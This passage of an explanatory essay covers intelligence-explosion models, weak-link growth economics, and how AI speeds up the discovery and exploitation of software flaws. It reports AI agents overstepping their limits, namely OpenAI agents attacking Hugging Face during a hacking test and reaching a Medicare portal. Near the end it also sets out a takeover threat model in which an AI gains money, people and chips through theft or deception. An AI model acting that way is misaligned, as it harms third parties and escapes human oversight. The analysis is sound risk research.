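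His hope for small experiments seems less well founded. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, summarises a study by Hans Gundlach and colleagues of how much more efficient AI training became between 2012 and 2023. They accounted for a 6,930-fold gain, of which a factor of 2,700 came from changes whose benefit depends on model size. Only a factor of 2.6 was independent of size, so small experiments would probably have revealed little of the total gain.

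Anthropic asked a group of Claude agents to work out how a weaker model could supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers had recovered 23% of the possible improvement in a week. The agents recovered 97% in 800 hours of combined work, which cost about $18,000 in computing. However, the result did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

Cunningham and colleagues suggest a more favourable reading of Gundlach's result. Companies may have found methods that suit large models because they were building large models. With a fixed supply of chips, they might have looked for different methods.

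Davidson gives a 10% to 40% chance of an explosion despite the bottlenecks. He defines an explosion as at least a 100,000-fold increase in effective training compute (computing power multiplied by algorithmic efficiency) in under a year, without more hardware.

### When would the loop sustain itself?

Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, ask when progress would keep getting faster even if a company added no people or chips. They multiply three quantities, and the acceleration sustains itself if

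return to research × research gained from better models × capability gained from better algorithms > 1

They set the return to research at one because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year. At that return, a company whose efficiency has doubled needs twice as much research effort to keep improving at the same rate. Doubling efficiency also raises a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, by about 4.5 points. For the loop to sustain itself, a 4.5-point gain has to double research effort, an increase of roughly 15% per point.

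The actual gain seems to be smaller. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was released in February 2025, when studies had not shown that AI made engineers faster. If engineers have become four times as productive since then, each point added about 9% to their productivity. Doubling efficiency would then make research only about 1.5 times as productive, and the acceleration would fade. Even 9% is probably too high, because it relies on Anthropic staff's own estimate and labour is only part of research.

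But this is an average over more than a year, and the gain per point has probably risen. Suppose the first ten points made engineers 1.5 times as productive and the last six accounted for the rest of the fourfold gain. Each of those six would have added about 18%, which is above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues therefore don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

They also cite OpenAI's July 2026 statement that the share of its research computing used for internal coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months. This suggests that OpenAI finds AI labour increasingly valuable. But it also means research inputs may have grown faster than the calculation assumes, in which case the return to research would be below one.

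Any acceleration might also be limited to work that is easy to check. AI could become much better at optimising training code, and perhaps at mathematics, while a lack of data held back its other skills. It could also speed up one part of model development until the parts it can't improve became the bottleneck, in which case the acceleration would not last.

In an October 2026 paper, Tadepalli divides AI progress into capability, which is the share of research tasks AI can do, and efficiency, which is how much research it produces per unit of computing on tasks it can already do. He finds that sustained acceleration requires fast enough progress in both.

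Suppose a company has 1,000 researchers and enough chips to run AI systems equivalent to another 9,000. If AI learns to do more tasks but becomes no more efficient, the company can't do more than ten times as much research, because it has to spread the same chips over more tasks. If AI becomes extremely efficient but can do only half the tasks, research is limited by how fast people can do the other half. With the elasticity Tadepalli uses, 0.61, even unlimited AI labour would then make research only about six times as productive.

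For each kind of progress, he calculates a return that has to exceed one.

| | Best estimate | 95% range | Share of simulations above one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | 3.45 | 0.60 to 8.22 | 85% |
| Efficiency | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 | 56% |
| Both | | | 49% |

To estimate the return on capability, Tadepalli uses METR's finding that the length of tasks AI can complete has doubled about every 131 days since 2023. From the distribution of task lengths in METR's test, he infers that each doubling lets AI take over about 60% of the work that only people could do before. This is a bold inference, since METR's 96 tasks may not resemble research at an AI company. Anthropic has divided its own research into 378 categories and rated how far AI has automated each one, but it publishes only overall shares, so Tadepalli could not use the individual ratings.

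He stresses that 49% is the share of simulations in which both conditions hold, not the probability of an explosion. The simulations draw their inputs from the range of published estimates. His model leaves out computing power for experiments, so it does not account for the bottleneck that Whitfill and Wu studied. If large experiments are hard to replace, his results overstate the potential for acceleration.

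### What the next measurements could show

The two sides of the argument about computing power imply different results for several things that AI companies could measure.

| Measurement | If computing power is the bottleneck | If labour can replace it |
|---|---|---|
| Overall progress when AI makes researchers five times as fast | Well below twice as fast | About twice as fast, by Redwood Research's guess |
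| Progress at a company that gets no new chips | Soon levels off, however many AI researchers it runs | Keeps responding to extra AI labour |
| Share of research spending on experiments as AI labour gets cheaper | Rises | Falls |
| Improvements found in small models | Often shrink or vanish in large ones | Mostly carry over |

The more optimistic researchers expect large effects once AI can do all AI research. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, Davidson and Houlden estimate about a 60% chance that a software intelligence explosion would fit more than three years of AI progress into less than one, and about a 20% chance that it would fit in more than ten. Forecasters in a small METR study from August 2025 were more cautious about the next few years. Experts gave a median chance of 20%, and superforecasters 8%, that effective compute would be growing three times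 as fast by 2029.

The key question for Cunningham and colleagues is whether research productivity rises by more than 15% per point on the capabilities index. For Tadepalli, it is how quickly models get cheaper to run at the same level of performance. His efficiency condition holds if efficiency grows by more than about 2.4 times a year, the rate at which he estimates research labour has grown. The estimates of efficiency growth he uses range from 1.1 to 3.2 times a year.

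A company could test for the bottleneck by randomly varying how much labour and computing power its teams get, but that would be expensive. Cunningham and colleagues suggest using AI labour for the experiment, or asking managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both. If doubling either alone would help little but doubling both would help a lot, more AI researchers would be of limited use until the company got more chips.

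## What do slow tasks do to economic growth?

Slow physical work can hold back a whole economy. If AI made every design, contract and computer program free tomorrow, builders would put up houses only a little faster, and nurses would look after about as many patients as before. Economists call such necessary but slowly improving tasks weak links. Charles Jones (2007) used the idea in *The Weak Link Theory of Economic Development* to help explain why people in the richest countries earn over 50 times as much as those in the poorest. He later applied it to AI with Philippe Aghion and Benjamin Jones. They suggest that growth may depend less on what an economy does well than on "what is essential and yet hard to improve".

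### When one input becomes unlimited

Suppose the elasticity of substitution between thinking and physical work, σ (sigma), is 0.3. If thinking becomes 10% cheaper relative to physical work, firms raise their ratio of thinking to physical work by only about 3%, so thinking's share of their spending falls.

Now take an economy that needs thinking (T) and physical work (P), and in which both are equally important at the start:

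output = (½ T^θ + ½ P^θ)^(1/θ), with θ = (σ − 1)/σ

This θ plays the same role as in Benjamin Jones's model. If σ is below one, θ is negative and P sets a ceiling on output. P is fixed at 1 throughout the table.

| Amount of thinking | Output if σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1 | σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.25 | 1.33 | 1.41 | 1.46 |
| 10 | 1.34 | 1.82 | 3.16 | 4.33 |
| 100 | 1.35 | 1.98 | 10 | 30.3 |
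| Unlimited | 1.35 | 2 | Unlimited | Unlimited |

At σ = 0.3, unlimited thinking raises output by 35%, and a tenfold increase in thinking achieves nearly all of that gain. Doubling physical work on top of unlimited thinking would double output, from 1.35 to 2.69 times its original level.

The history of computers suggests that σ is below one. Jones and Tonetti (2026) note in *Past Automation and Future A.I.* that a chip now holds about 50 million times as many transistors as one did in the 1970s. Yet computers' share of income in American private business peaked at about 4.3% around 2000 and has since fallen to 3%. If computers could easily replace other inputs, businesses would have spent a growing share of their money on them.

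### Where past growth came from

Jones and Tonetti, both at Stanford, use the weak-link model to estimate how much American growth since 1950 depended on automation. In their model, either people or machines can do a task, and firms hand it to machines once these become cheaper. At that moment the machine costs exactly as much as the worker, so the switch itself saves nothing. The gain comes afterwards, because machines improve faster than people:

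productivity growth = baseline + capital's share of income × (improvement of machines − improvement of people)

Baseline productivity growth comes from people's own improvement and other sources, such as better products. In private business, productivity grew by 1.2% a year from 1950 to 2023, and the baseline's contribution was zero or slightly negative. Since capital received 35% of income, machines must have improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people. Jones and Tonetti calculate that if firms had automated no more tasks after 1950, at least 87% of the productivity growth would not have happened. Machines would have kept improving, but only at the one-third of tasks they already did.

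These results depend on an unusual measurement of automation. Jones and Tonetti had an OpenAI research tool list essential tasks and judge how far firms had automated them in each decade. The tool estimated the automated share at 33% in 1950 and 81% in 2023. They call the measurement "heroic". In their own checks, assuming that automation was only half as fast cuts the minimum advantage of machines over people from 3.6 points a year to 0.1, which would leave little support for their argument.

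### What infinite software would be worth

Suppose machines became infinitely productive at tasks that account for a share s of GDP, and nothing else changed. In the weak-link model, output would be multiplied by

(1 / (1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ))

Software is about 2% of American GDP. Jones (2026) used it as an example in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, a talk at Stanford, and concluded that with infinite software "we'd be just 2% richer". The formula gives 2% if σ is 0.5. At 0.3, the value Jones and Tonetti prefer, the gain is 0.9%.

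They also apply the formula to all cognitive work, meaning anything a remote worker could do on a computer. If this work is a third of GDP, making it infinitely productive raises output by about 19%. According to Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026), Jones also gets 19% in a *Journal of Economic Perspectives* article, but he assumes that cognitive labour is half of all inputs. With that share, the formula gives 19% if σ is 0.2.

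The 19% figure assumes that nothing else changes, so the accountants and programmers whom AI replaces produce nothing afterwards. If they all moved into the jobs that other people still do, which also account for a third of GDP, and were just as good at them, labour in those jobs would double and output would rise by about 48%. Few accountants could start work as electricians next month, so 19% is a better estimate for the short run than for the long run.

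The same assumption makes a much larger difference when AI can do nearly everything. If people still had to do 5% of tasks, Jones and Tonetti's formula would give a 3.6-fold increase in output. Moving everyone into those tasks could multiply output by up to 20 again, for a total increase of about 70-fold. Binder's argument about the one task in 20 relied on the same effect. The size of the increase therefore depends on how many people can learn the remaining jobs.

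### Two scenarios for growth

For the longer run, Jones and Tonetti simulate an economy in which automation also speeds up research. Higher output pays for more research, research improves machines, and better machines take over more tasks. In these simulations, workers do move to the tasks that remain. In one scenario, the pattern of American private business continues. In the other, machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry. Jones calls this scenario "Moore's Law Everywhere", after the rule that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years.

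| | Continuation of the past | Moore's Law everywhere |
|---|---|---|
| How much faster machines improve than people | 3.6 points a year | 9.5 points a year |
| Share of people's remaining tasks that machines take over each year | 1.7% | about 4% |
| Result | Incomes in 2060 are 13% higher than with steady growth | Growth reaches 13% a year by 2040 |

The 13% growth rate comes from Jones's talk in May 2026, while the paper's March version has growth approaching 10% by 2040. In that version's fast scenario, incomes become infinite shortly before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. Infinite income suggests the equations no longer describe a real economy, but they still imply extremely fast growth by then. The scenario also starts in 2020 with growth already more than twice the usual 2% a year. American growth has not jumped like that, so if the acceleration is still to come,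 these dates should be later.

Whether growth eventually explodes depends on a quantity they call Φ (capital phi):

Φ ≈ (improvement of people + automation rate / (1 − σ)) / growth of total output

Growth settles at a steady rate if Φ is below one and keeps accelerating if Φ is above one. With people improving by 0.5% a year and output growing by 3%, Φ is 0.95 in the slow scenario, which continues past trends, and about 2 in the fast one. In the slow scenario, growth would still approach 19% a year in the very long run, but extremely slowly.

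### Intelligence saturation

Kording and Marinescu divide the economy into an intelligence sector and a physical sector, each of which combines labour with its own kind of capital. Intelligence makes physical work more effective but can't replace it, so they treat the sectors as complements, using an elasticity of substitution from studies of labour and capital in manufacturing. If physical production is fixed, extra AI eventually adds almost nothing to output, an effect they call intelligence saturation.

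Their model also follows the workers whom AI replaces. At first, cheaper intelligence makes the whole economy more productive, and wages rise. But as AI takes over more intelligence tasks, people crowd into physical work. Each extra worker there has fewer machines and less space, and so adds less output. In their baseline simulation, this crowding eventually outweighs the productivity gain, and wages fall. More physical capital would help by making these workers more productive.

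The order of events depends on how fast AI grows. If the stock of AI capital doubles every six months, wages rise while AI automates intelligence work and level off some time after it replaces the sector's last worker.

If the sectors can replace each other, as when people watch a recorded concert instead of going to one, output gains more from AI because the economy can shift towards whatever AI makes cheap. Wages do worse while automation is under way, since virtual products compete with the physical work people are moving into. But once AI has automated all intelligence tasks, further growth in AI can raise wages without limit.

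Kording and Marinescu argue for saturation partly by citing evidence that people with higher IQs are not proportionately more successful. That is weak evidence about AI systems, which differ from people far more than people differ from one another. Their model still provides a useful test. In it, automation can lower wages only if the share of people working in the intelligence sector falls, and statisticians can track that share.

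### Bottleneck work and other work

In *We Won't Be Missed* (2025), the economist Pascual Restrepo divides work into bottleneck work, without which growth stalls, and supplementary work, which is valuable but which the economy can keep growing without more of. He assumes that AI can eventually do all valuable work, given enough computing power. Under that assumption, the economy automates all the bottlenecks and grows by adding computing power, while people may keep some supplementary work. Wages approach the cost of the computing power needed to do the same job. Labour's share of income approaches zero because the economy grows so much larger than what people contribute.

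This result depends on automating every bottleneck. Jones and Tonetti list work that people may keep doing for decades, including rewiring a renovated building, comforting a patient with dementia, teaching a kindergarten class and playing professional sport. An economy could keep growing with no more footballers than today, but it would struggle to grow without more wiring. If machines never learned to do the wiring, electricians would limit growth and their pay would rise as they became scarcer. When Jones and Tonetti assume that people always keep a few essential tasks, nearly all income eventually goes to labour, the opposite of Restrepo's result, and growth falls to the rate at which people improve at those tasks, about 0.5% a year.

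### Could AI break the pattern?

For most of the period Jones and Tonetti studied, engineers automated one kind of task at a time. The blog Bayesian Investor objects that AI systems now learn skills that carry over between tasks, and that this change is too recent to show up in data that end between 2017 and 2023. Its author expects robots to match people at general labour by about 2030 and growth to reach at least 30% a year by 2040.

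Jones and Tonetti's model allows for part of this. In one version, machines take over every task, output depends only on machines, and growth explodes. But the model reaches that point by extrapolating from the history since 1950, so it can't represent a sudden arrival of general-purpose robots. The forecast relies on robots that nobody has built yet. It cites AI's rapid progress on METR's tasks and claims that this progress will carry over to physical work, but factory robot installations were flat up to 2024.

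Bayesian Investor is only partly right to argue that the elasticity stops mattering once people are no longer the weak links. The blog also predicts that energy will limit growth after 2030, and if σ is below one, scarce energy would hold back output just as scarce electricians do.

New goods are harder to model. Jones and Tonetti allow new ways of doing old tasks, such as tilling with a tractor instead of an ox, but keep the list of tasks fixed. They report that a more complicated version with new goods gives many of the same predictions. The software example has a similar limitation, because the 2% share reflects what software does today. Software that could control a building robot would take over work that statisticians now count as construction, so its share, s, would be much larger. GDP also leaves out some benefits. Conversable Economist points out that longer healthy lives could matter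 more to people than faster growth.

Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, asks for several changes to Jones and Tonetti's model.

| Coey's point | How far the models allow for it |
|---|---|
| Companies will aim research at the bottlenecks | Jones and Tonetti don't allow for this: new ideas improve machines at all tasks by the same percentage |
| AI can improve itself | Partly: automation speeds up research, but AI has no feedback loop of its own |
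| AI supplies digital workers whose number can grow quickly | Partly: machines replace workers, but investment is fixed at 20% of output. Kording and Marinescu let AI capital double every six months |
| AI may make new ideas easier to find | Jones and Tonetti keep φ, which describes this, at −2 |
| People and AI often do a task together | Jones and Tonetti let either do it alone, though better machines at one task make workers at other tasks more valuable |

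If the bottleneck is physical, digital workers alone would not remove it, since Kording and Marinescu find that gains level off even when AI capital doubles twice a year. The point about research seems more serious, because the scarcest tasks are also the most profitable to automate. The value of φ also matters a great deal. Φ is proportional to 1/(1 − φ), so raising φ from −2 to −1 with everything else unchanged would lift Φ in the slow scenario from 0.95 to about 1.4. Growth would then eventually explode even if machines kept improving at their historical rate. Coey concedes that suggesting such changes is much easier than building a model that includes them.

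### What the models disagree about

Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) found in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* that experts disagreed mainly about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and less about how fast AI would progress. Three assumptions account for most of that disagreement about economic effects.

| | Elasticity | Pace of physical automation | Work that stays with people |
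|---|---|---|---|
| Jones and Tonetti | 0.3 between tasks | Gradual, at one of two historical rates | None or 3%, depending on the version |
| Kording and Marinescu's baseline | Below one between the two sectors | Much slower than for intelligence work | Physical work |
| Restrepo | Matters little once machines can do every bottleneck task | Complete in the end | Some supplementary work |
| Bayesian Investor | Matters little after about 2030 | General-purpose robots by about 2030 | Little that growth depends on |

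The elasticity of substitution is the quantity we can best estimate from existing data. Jones and Tonetti cite estimates for labour and capital that mostly lie between 0.3 and 0.7, and argue that the elasticity between individual tasks must be lower still. But these estimates come from economies in which machines could not do most thinking, and nobody knows whether they will hold when that changes.

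The pace of physical automation probably matters most for economic growth over the next 20 years. Jones and Tonetti use the same elasticity in both scenarios and change mainly how fast machines improve, yet one scenario leads to slightly higher incomes in 2060 and the other to explosive growth. Robot production and the range of jobs robots can do reliably should show within a few years which scenario is closer to reality.

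The share of tasks that machines can never do determines whether growth eventually explodes or slows to a crawl. That share will also take the longest to find out. In Jones and Tonetti's slower scenario, these futures look the same for the next 75 years.

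## Who gains first from an uneven speed-up, and what risks come with it?

If physical work holds back growth for decades, AI could change who holds power long before it makes most people much richer or healthier. AI speeds up symbolic work first, and that is largely how people compete for money, control of computers and public opinion. Whoever has the best AI systems could gain an advantage in trading, hacking or campaigning while patients are still waiting for new drugs.

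In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei imagines a data centre with 50 million geniuses who can take ten mental steps for each one of ours, and asks what a national security adviser should worry about. He fears that an autocratic government could use them for surveillance, propaganda and strategic advice, which require mostly computers, and for armed drones, which factories have to build. Autocrats today are limited by their need for people to carry out their orders, because some people refuse.

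### The order so far

Capabilities have arrived in roughly this order. AI systems matched the best human forecasters and out-argued champion debaters before the FDA had approved any AI-discovered drug. There is much less evidence that power has shifted. Wang found no sign that language models beat the stock market, and the opinions that AI changed in experiments mostly reverted within months.

Owners of whatever stays scarce also gain. In his talk on AI and the economy, Charles Jones points out that weak links earn high returns, citing the machines of ASML, which sells no AI. The same can apply to workers. In 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said that medical schools should stop training radiologists, but there are now more of them and they earn more, because they do more than read scans. Jones does expect wages to fall in jobs where AI can do every task, such as driving for Uber. So the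 first people to gain from faster thinking may include chipmakers and electricians as well as AI companies.

### Why one broken link can be enough

Jones concludes that weak links slow the benefits of AI but may speed up its risks. If every task in a chain is necessary, improving one helps little, but disabling one can stop the whole chain. His example is a criminal who uses an AI with superhuman programming skills to hack the financial system or a virology laboratory.

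The weak-link formula gives an idea of how lopsided this is. Take an economy with 20 equally important tasks, each with a productivity x of 1:

output = ((x₁^θ + x₂^θ + … + x₂₀^θ) / 20)^(1/θ)

With Jones and Tonetti's elasticity of 0.3, θ is −2.33.

| What happens to one of the 20 tasks | Change in output |
|---|---|
| It becomes infinitely productive | +2% |
| It becomes half as productive | −8% |
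| It becomes a tenth as productive | −65% |
| It stops | −100% |

The formula exaggerates the damage from short interruptions, because companies have inventory, backups and other suppliers. The loss also lasts only until someone repairs the link, so repair speed matters as much as attack speed.

### How fast AI finds flaws

Cybersecurity is the best place to compare the two speeds, because researchers measure both. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) gives models tasks that require finding and exploiting a weakness in a computer system. It then estimates the length of task, measured in the time a human expert would need, that a model can complete 80% of the time. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that the institute estimated in November 2025 that this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, and two newer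 models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, have since exceeded both trends. Claude Sonnet 4.5 could manage tasks of about 16 minutes. Mythos Preview succeeded on every attempt at all six tasks that would take an expert more than eight hours.

Six tasks are too few for a precise trend, and AISI had timed few experts on them. AISI also ran a simulated attack on a small company network, in which the attacker starts with access and has to complete 32 steps. Mythos Preview succeeded in six out of ten attempts, but nobody was defending the network. An attack is a chain of necessary steps too, so a defender can often stop it by blocking one of them. If all 32 steps are equally hard, a 60% overall success rate implies a 98.4% success rate on each step. A defence that reduced the rate per step to 95% would cut the overall rate to 19%. But an attacker who can easily try again would still succeed after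 about five attempts on average, unless someone noticed the earlier ones.

Anthropic has also used its models to search open-source programs for flaws. The table shows figures for May and November. The May count of possible flaws comes from Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), and the other May figures come from Openwall (2026), which copied them from Anthropic's public dashboard. The November figures come from the dashboard itself (Anthropic, 2026). Maintainers are the programmers, often volunteers, who look after an open-source program.

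| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 | Increase per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 | about 91 |
| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 | about 21 |
| Flaws patched | 97 | 629 | about 3 |

The first increase is somewhat too high because the May figure covers only Mythos Preview, while the November one also covers other Claude models. Human review limits how many flaws Anthropic reports. By November, outside security firms had checked 6,376 possible flaws and judged 94% of them real, but had not had time to report all the real ones. At the average rate since May, maintainers would need nearly four years to patch the flaws Anthropic has already reported. Some maintainers have asked the company to send reports more slowly.

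These are Anthropic's own numbers. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) complained that so few patches seemed odd and that the company was asking the public to trust it without details. Anthropic thinks its count misses some patches. Its dashboard lists a cryptographic fingerprint of each finding so that outsiders can later check that the company didn't change the details, but they can't yet judge most of the findings for themselves.

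### How fast people repair them

A patch protects users only once they install it. IT Brew's *By the numbers*, citing Verizon's annual study of data breaches, reports that organisations took a median of 43 days in 2025 to fix flaws that attackers were already exploiting, up from 32 the year before. The median number of such flaws they had to fix rose from 11 to 16. Both figures rose by between a third and a half, so security teams may have kept working at the same rate while the number of flaws grew. The share of these flaws fixed completely fell from 38% to 26%, according to the security company Eclypsium. The credit-rating agency Moody's, using other data, found a median of 87 days, and 107 for flaws without known attacks, as Infosecurity Magazine's *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody’s Finds* reports.

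Attackers have become much faster. The average time from the release of a patch to the first attack on the flaw fell from 63 days in 2018 to −1 day in 2024 and an estimated −7 days in 2025, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*. A negative number means that, on average, the first attack came before the patch. Most of this decline happened before AI was good at hacking. Verizon's researchers also blame the rise in such attacks more on slow patching than on AI, according to CPO Magazine's *Verizon 2026 DBIR*.

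Writing patches faster would help only a little. Anthropic says that a serious flaw found by Mythos Preview takes two weeks to patch on average. If organisations then take 43 days to install the patch, the whole repair takes 57 days, and writing the patch instantly would make it only 1.3 times as fast. Installing patches in a hurry is also risky, because each one can break something that worked before. *Bugmageddon?* (Hendrix and Faler, 2026) reports that Bank of America brought in 1,000 contractors to deal with flaws that Mythos had found. It also describes a week in November when Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase, the US aviation regulator and others suffered outages that may have come from rushed patches.

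### Can defenders go first?

Defenders can use the same AI systems, and they have one lasting advantage. Once users install the fix for a flaw, no attacker can use that flaw again, however good AI becomes. Anthropic therefore gave Mythos Preview to about 50 organisations that run important software before releasing any model of that class to the public. Within about a month, these organisations found more than 10,000 serious flaws. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older model. Companies that used another Claude model to repair their own code patched more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks, since they didn't have to wait for volunteers.

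Moody's cites an AISI estimate that models anyone can download are four to seven months behind the best ones in hacking skill, which gives defenders a head start of roughly that long. A typical organisation can find a flaw, patch it and install the fix in that time. But it is too short for the slower half of organisations, and for flaws that maintainers don't get to for months.

PHP2Shell, a pair of flaws in the programming language behind about 70% of websites, is an example of a wasted head start. According to AI Central's *Examine Your Assumptions*, researchers found the flaws with GPT-5.6 Sol in August 2026, and a second company independently found them within days using a different model. The patch came out on 21 October. Someone had already tried to use the flaws on 17 October, according to The Costa Rica News' *AI Cuts the Time to Detect and Exploit Digital Vulnerabilities*. The first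 reported attacks after the details became public came 19 minutes later.

The number of known flaws can grow faster than the danger they pose. SC Media's *AI ‘solved’ the wrong half of the vulnerability management lifecycle*, a commentary by a security specialist, argues that most flaws don't matter to most organisations, because an attacker can't reach them or they affect nothing important. Researchers published more than 40,000 flaws in 2025, while the US government's catalogue of flaws that attackers have used has only about 1,300 entries since 2021. Google's figures, as reported by AI Central, support this view. Attacks on flaws without a patch rose by about 40%, from an average of eight a month in 2025 to eleven in 2026, while the number of published flaws more than doubled. But there were 22 such attacks in August, so this slower growth may not last. Attackers also have ways to break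 in that don't rely on flaws. Even after a record rise, flaws accounted for 31% of breaches in Verizon's *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026).

### Machine time and human time

Once an attacker is inside a network, defenders have to notice, decide what to do and stop the attack. They have become much better at noticing. SecurityWeek reports that intruders went undetected for a median of 14 days in 2025, down from 146 in 2015. When AI agents attacked the Dutch Institute of Vulnerability Disclosure in September 2026, detection took 19 minutes, but 19 hours passed before the response began, and containing the attack took another nine, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Security Teams Must Shift from Patching to Mitigation in the AI Era*. Instant detection would have shortened the episode by about 1%.

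AI companies have been slow to notice what their own agents were doing. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models, from 11 to 13 July 2026, during a test of their hacking skills. OpenAI traced the attack to its agents on 20 July, a week after it ended. In June, an OpenAI agent had gained access to an Australian Medicare portal. The Australian government learned of this on 10 September, at least ten weeks later.

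These waits happened because people needed time to spot something unusual, work out whose agent had done it and decide whom to tell, not because of any physical cause. Companies can shorten such delays with better records and a duty to report quickly. Moody's adds that no criminal group is publicly known to have run an attack on the scale of those that escaped from developers' tests. It expects this to change as powerful models get cheaper and easier to obtain.

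Dick O'Brien, an analyst at the security company Symantec, told a conference in November that organisations should assume attackers will get in, and measure how quickly they can limit the damage. He recommends giving each program and agent as few permissions as possible and blocking suspicious behaviour automatically. Automatic blocks, like trading halts, give people time to think.

### Do physical limits buy time?

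Many of the worst outcomes people fear from AI would require factories, although hacking does not. To take over the world, an AI system would need electricity, chips, and people or machines to maintain them. Some economists find this reassuring. In Jones and Tonetti's model, weak links delay explosive growth by about 75 years, but that is the time until an economic boom. By Jones's own argument about broken links, an attack can come much sooner. A summary of their talk by Princeton's Bendheim Center for Finance (2026) is therefore too optimistic when it concludes that the delay may give humanity time to deal with inequality, politics and AI's existential risks.

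Amodei calls the lack of a physical body the best counterargument to his fear of an AI takeover. He replies that AI systems could take control of existing machines, such as self-driving cars, or help build new robots. He also doubts they would need bodies, since people already do a lot of work for clients and employers they have never met. Both the objection and his replies have merit.

| What the AI needs | How it could get it without a body | Where this could fail |
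|---|---|---|
| Money | Trade, sell services or steal | Trading profits are doubtful, and banks check identities and freeze accounts |
| People | Hire, persuade or deceive them | They may ask questions, lose interest or go to the police |
| Skilled hands | Guide beginners or pay experts | Beginners make mistakes, and suppliers can refuse orders |
| Chips and electricity | Use existing data centres | The owners can switch them off if they notice in time |
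| Independence from people | Direct the construction of robots and factories | It takes years, many people would see it, and it depends on firms such as ASML |

The early steps look much easier than the last one. Scammers already get money and cooperation from people they have never met. Access to skilled manual work is harder to judge. AISI found that non-experts were almost five times as likely to write a feasible laboratory protocol with AI as with the internet alone, according to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds*. But in Hong and colleagues' trial, AI gave beginners only modest help with carrying out a protocol. An AI could also try each step many times, as in a network attack, though every failed attempt gives people another chance to notice.

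Physical limits therefore protect people best against an AI that would try to operate without humans. As long as the AI depends on human workers to run power stations and chip factories, killing or disabling them would also cut off the power and chips it needs. These limits offer much less protection against a person who uses AI to cause harm, because that person can already act in the physical world and may not care what happens to the economy afterwards.

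In biology, slow physical processes can favour the attacker. Amodei notes that a pathogen spreads by itself, while defenders have to detect it and then organise vaccines and treatment for huge numbers of people. Even Moderna's Covid-19 vaccine took most of a year. He calls it "very flimsy protection" to rely on most disturbed people lacking the patience for an attack that would take months to prepare. He thinks defence has better prospects in cybersecurity.

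### Which delays to remove and which to keep

Slow trials, crowded laboratories and overloaded grids delay mainly the benefits of AI, so there is a strong case for relieving these bottlenecks. Amodei wants better-prepared drug regulators, as well as faster vaccine development and better air purification to defend against biological attacks. Relieving the bottlenecks would then make people safer as well as healthier, provided the faster laboratories check who their customers are.

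Some delays are worth adding. Companies that make DNA to order could screen every request for dangerous sequences, though honest customers would wait slightly longer. American law doesn't require this, and Amodei cites an MIT study in which 36 of 38 suppliers filled an order containing the sequence of the 1918 flu. He supports mandatory screening, but says it should complement safeguards in AI models, not replace them.

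Other protective delays may be losing their value. By convention, researchers keep a software flaw secret for 90 days, or for about 45 days after a patch comes out, so that users can update first. This protects users only if nobody else finds the flaw in the meantime. Two companies with different AI models found the PHP2Shell flaw within days of each other, so an attacker could presumably have found it too. A shorter wait would put more pressure on companies to patch, but it would expose users who are slow to install the patch.

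Chips are the obvious physical chokepoint to watch because the most advanced ones depend on a handful of factories and a single maker of EUV machines. Jones asks whether governments should tax AI processors and spend the revenue on safety, since AI companies don't bear all of the risk they create. American agencies value preventing one death at about $10 million, so avoiding a 1% chance of dying is worth about $100,000 per person, which is more than a year's GDP per head. Spread over 20 years, that is about 5% of GDP a year. This estimate assumes that the money would remove the whole risk, but Jones thinks $100 billion a year, a third of 1% of American GDP, would be easy to justify. Watching chips will become less effective if the same hardware can run ever more capable models, as it has in recent years.

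The most disputed proposal is to slow down AI development. In his January essay, Amodei wanted governments to start with transparency rules and go further only if the evidence of danger became stronger. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), he called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordination between companies on the pace of progress, and international cooperation. Anthropic committed to having outside evaluators, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed and promised to match it. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that the industry as a whole didn't need to slow down, and President Trump said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes".

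A slower pace would help most where the people doing the slower work can use the extra time. In a six-month pause, maintainers working at their rate since May would patch about 590 of the nearly 4,500 unfixed flaws that Anthropic has reported. Paying more people to review and repair flaws and install the fixes would reduce the backlog with or without a pause.
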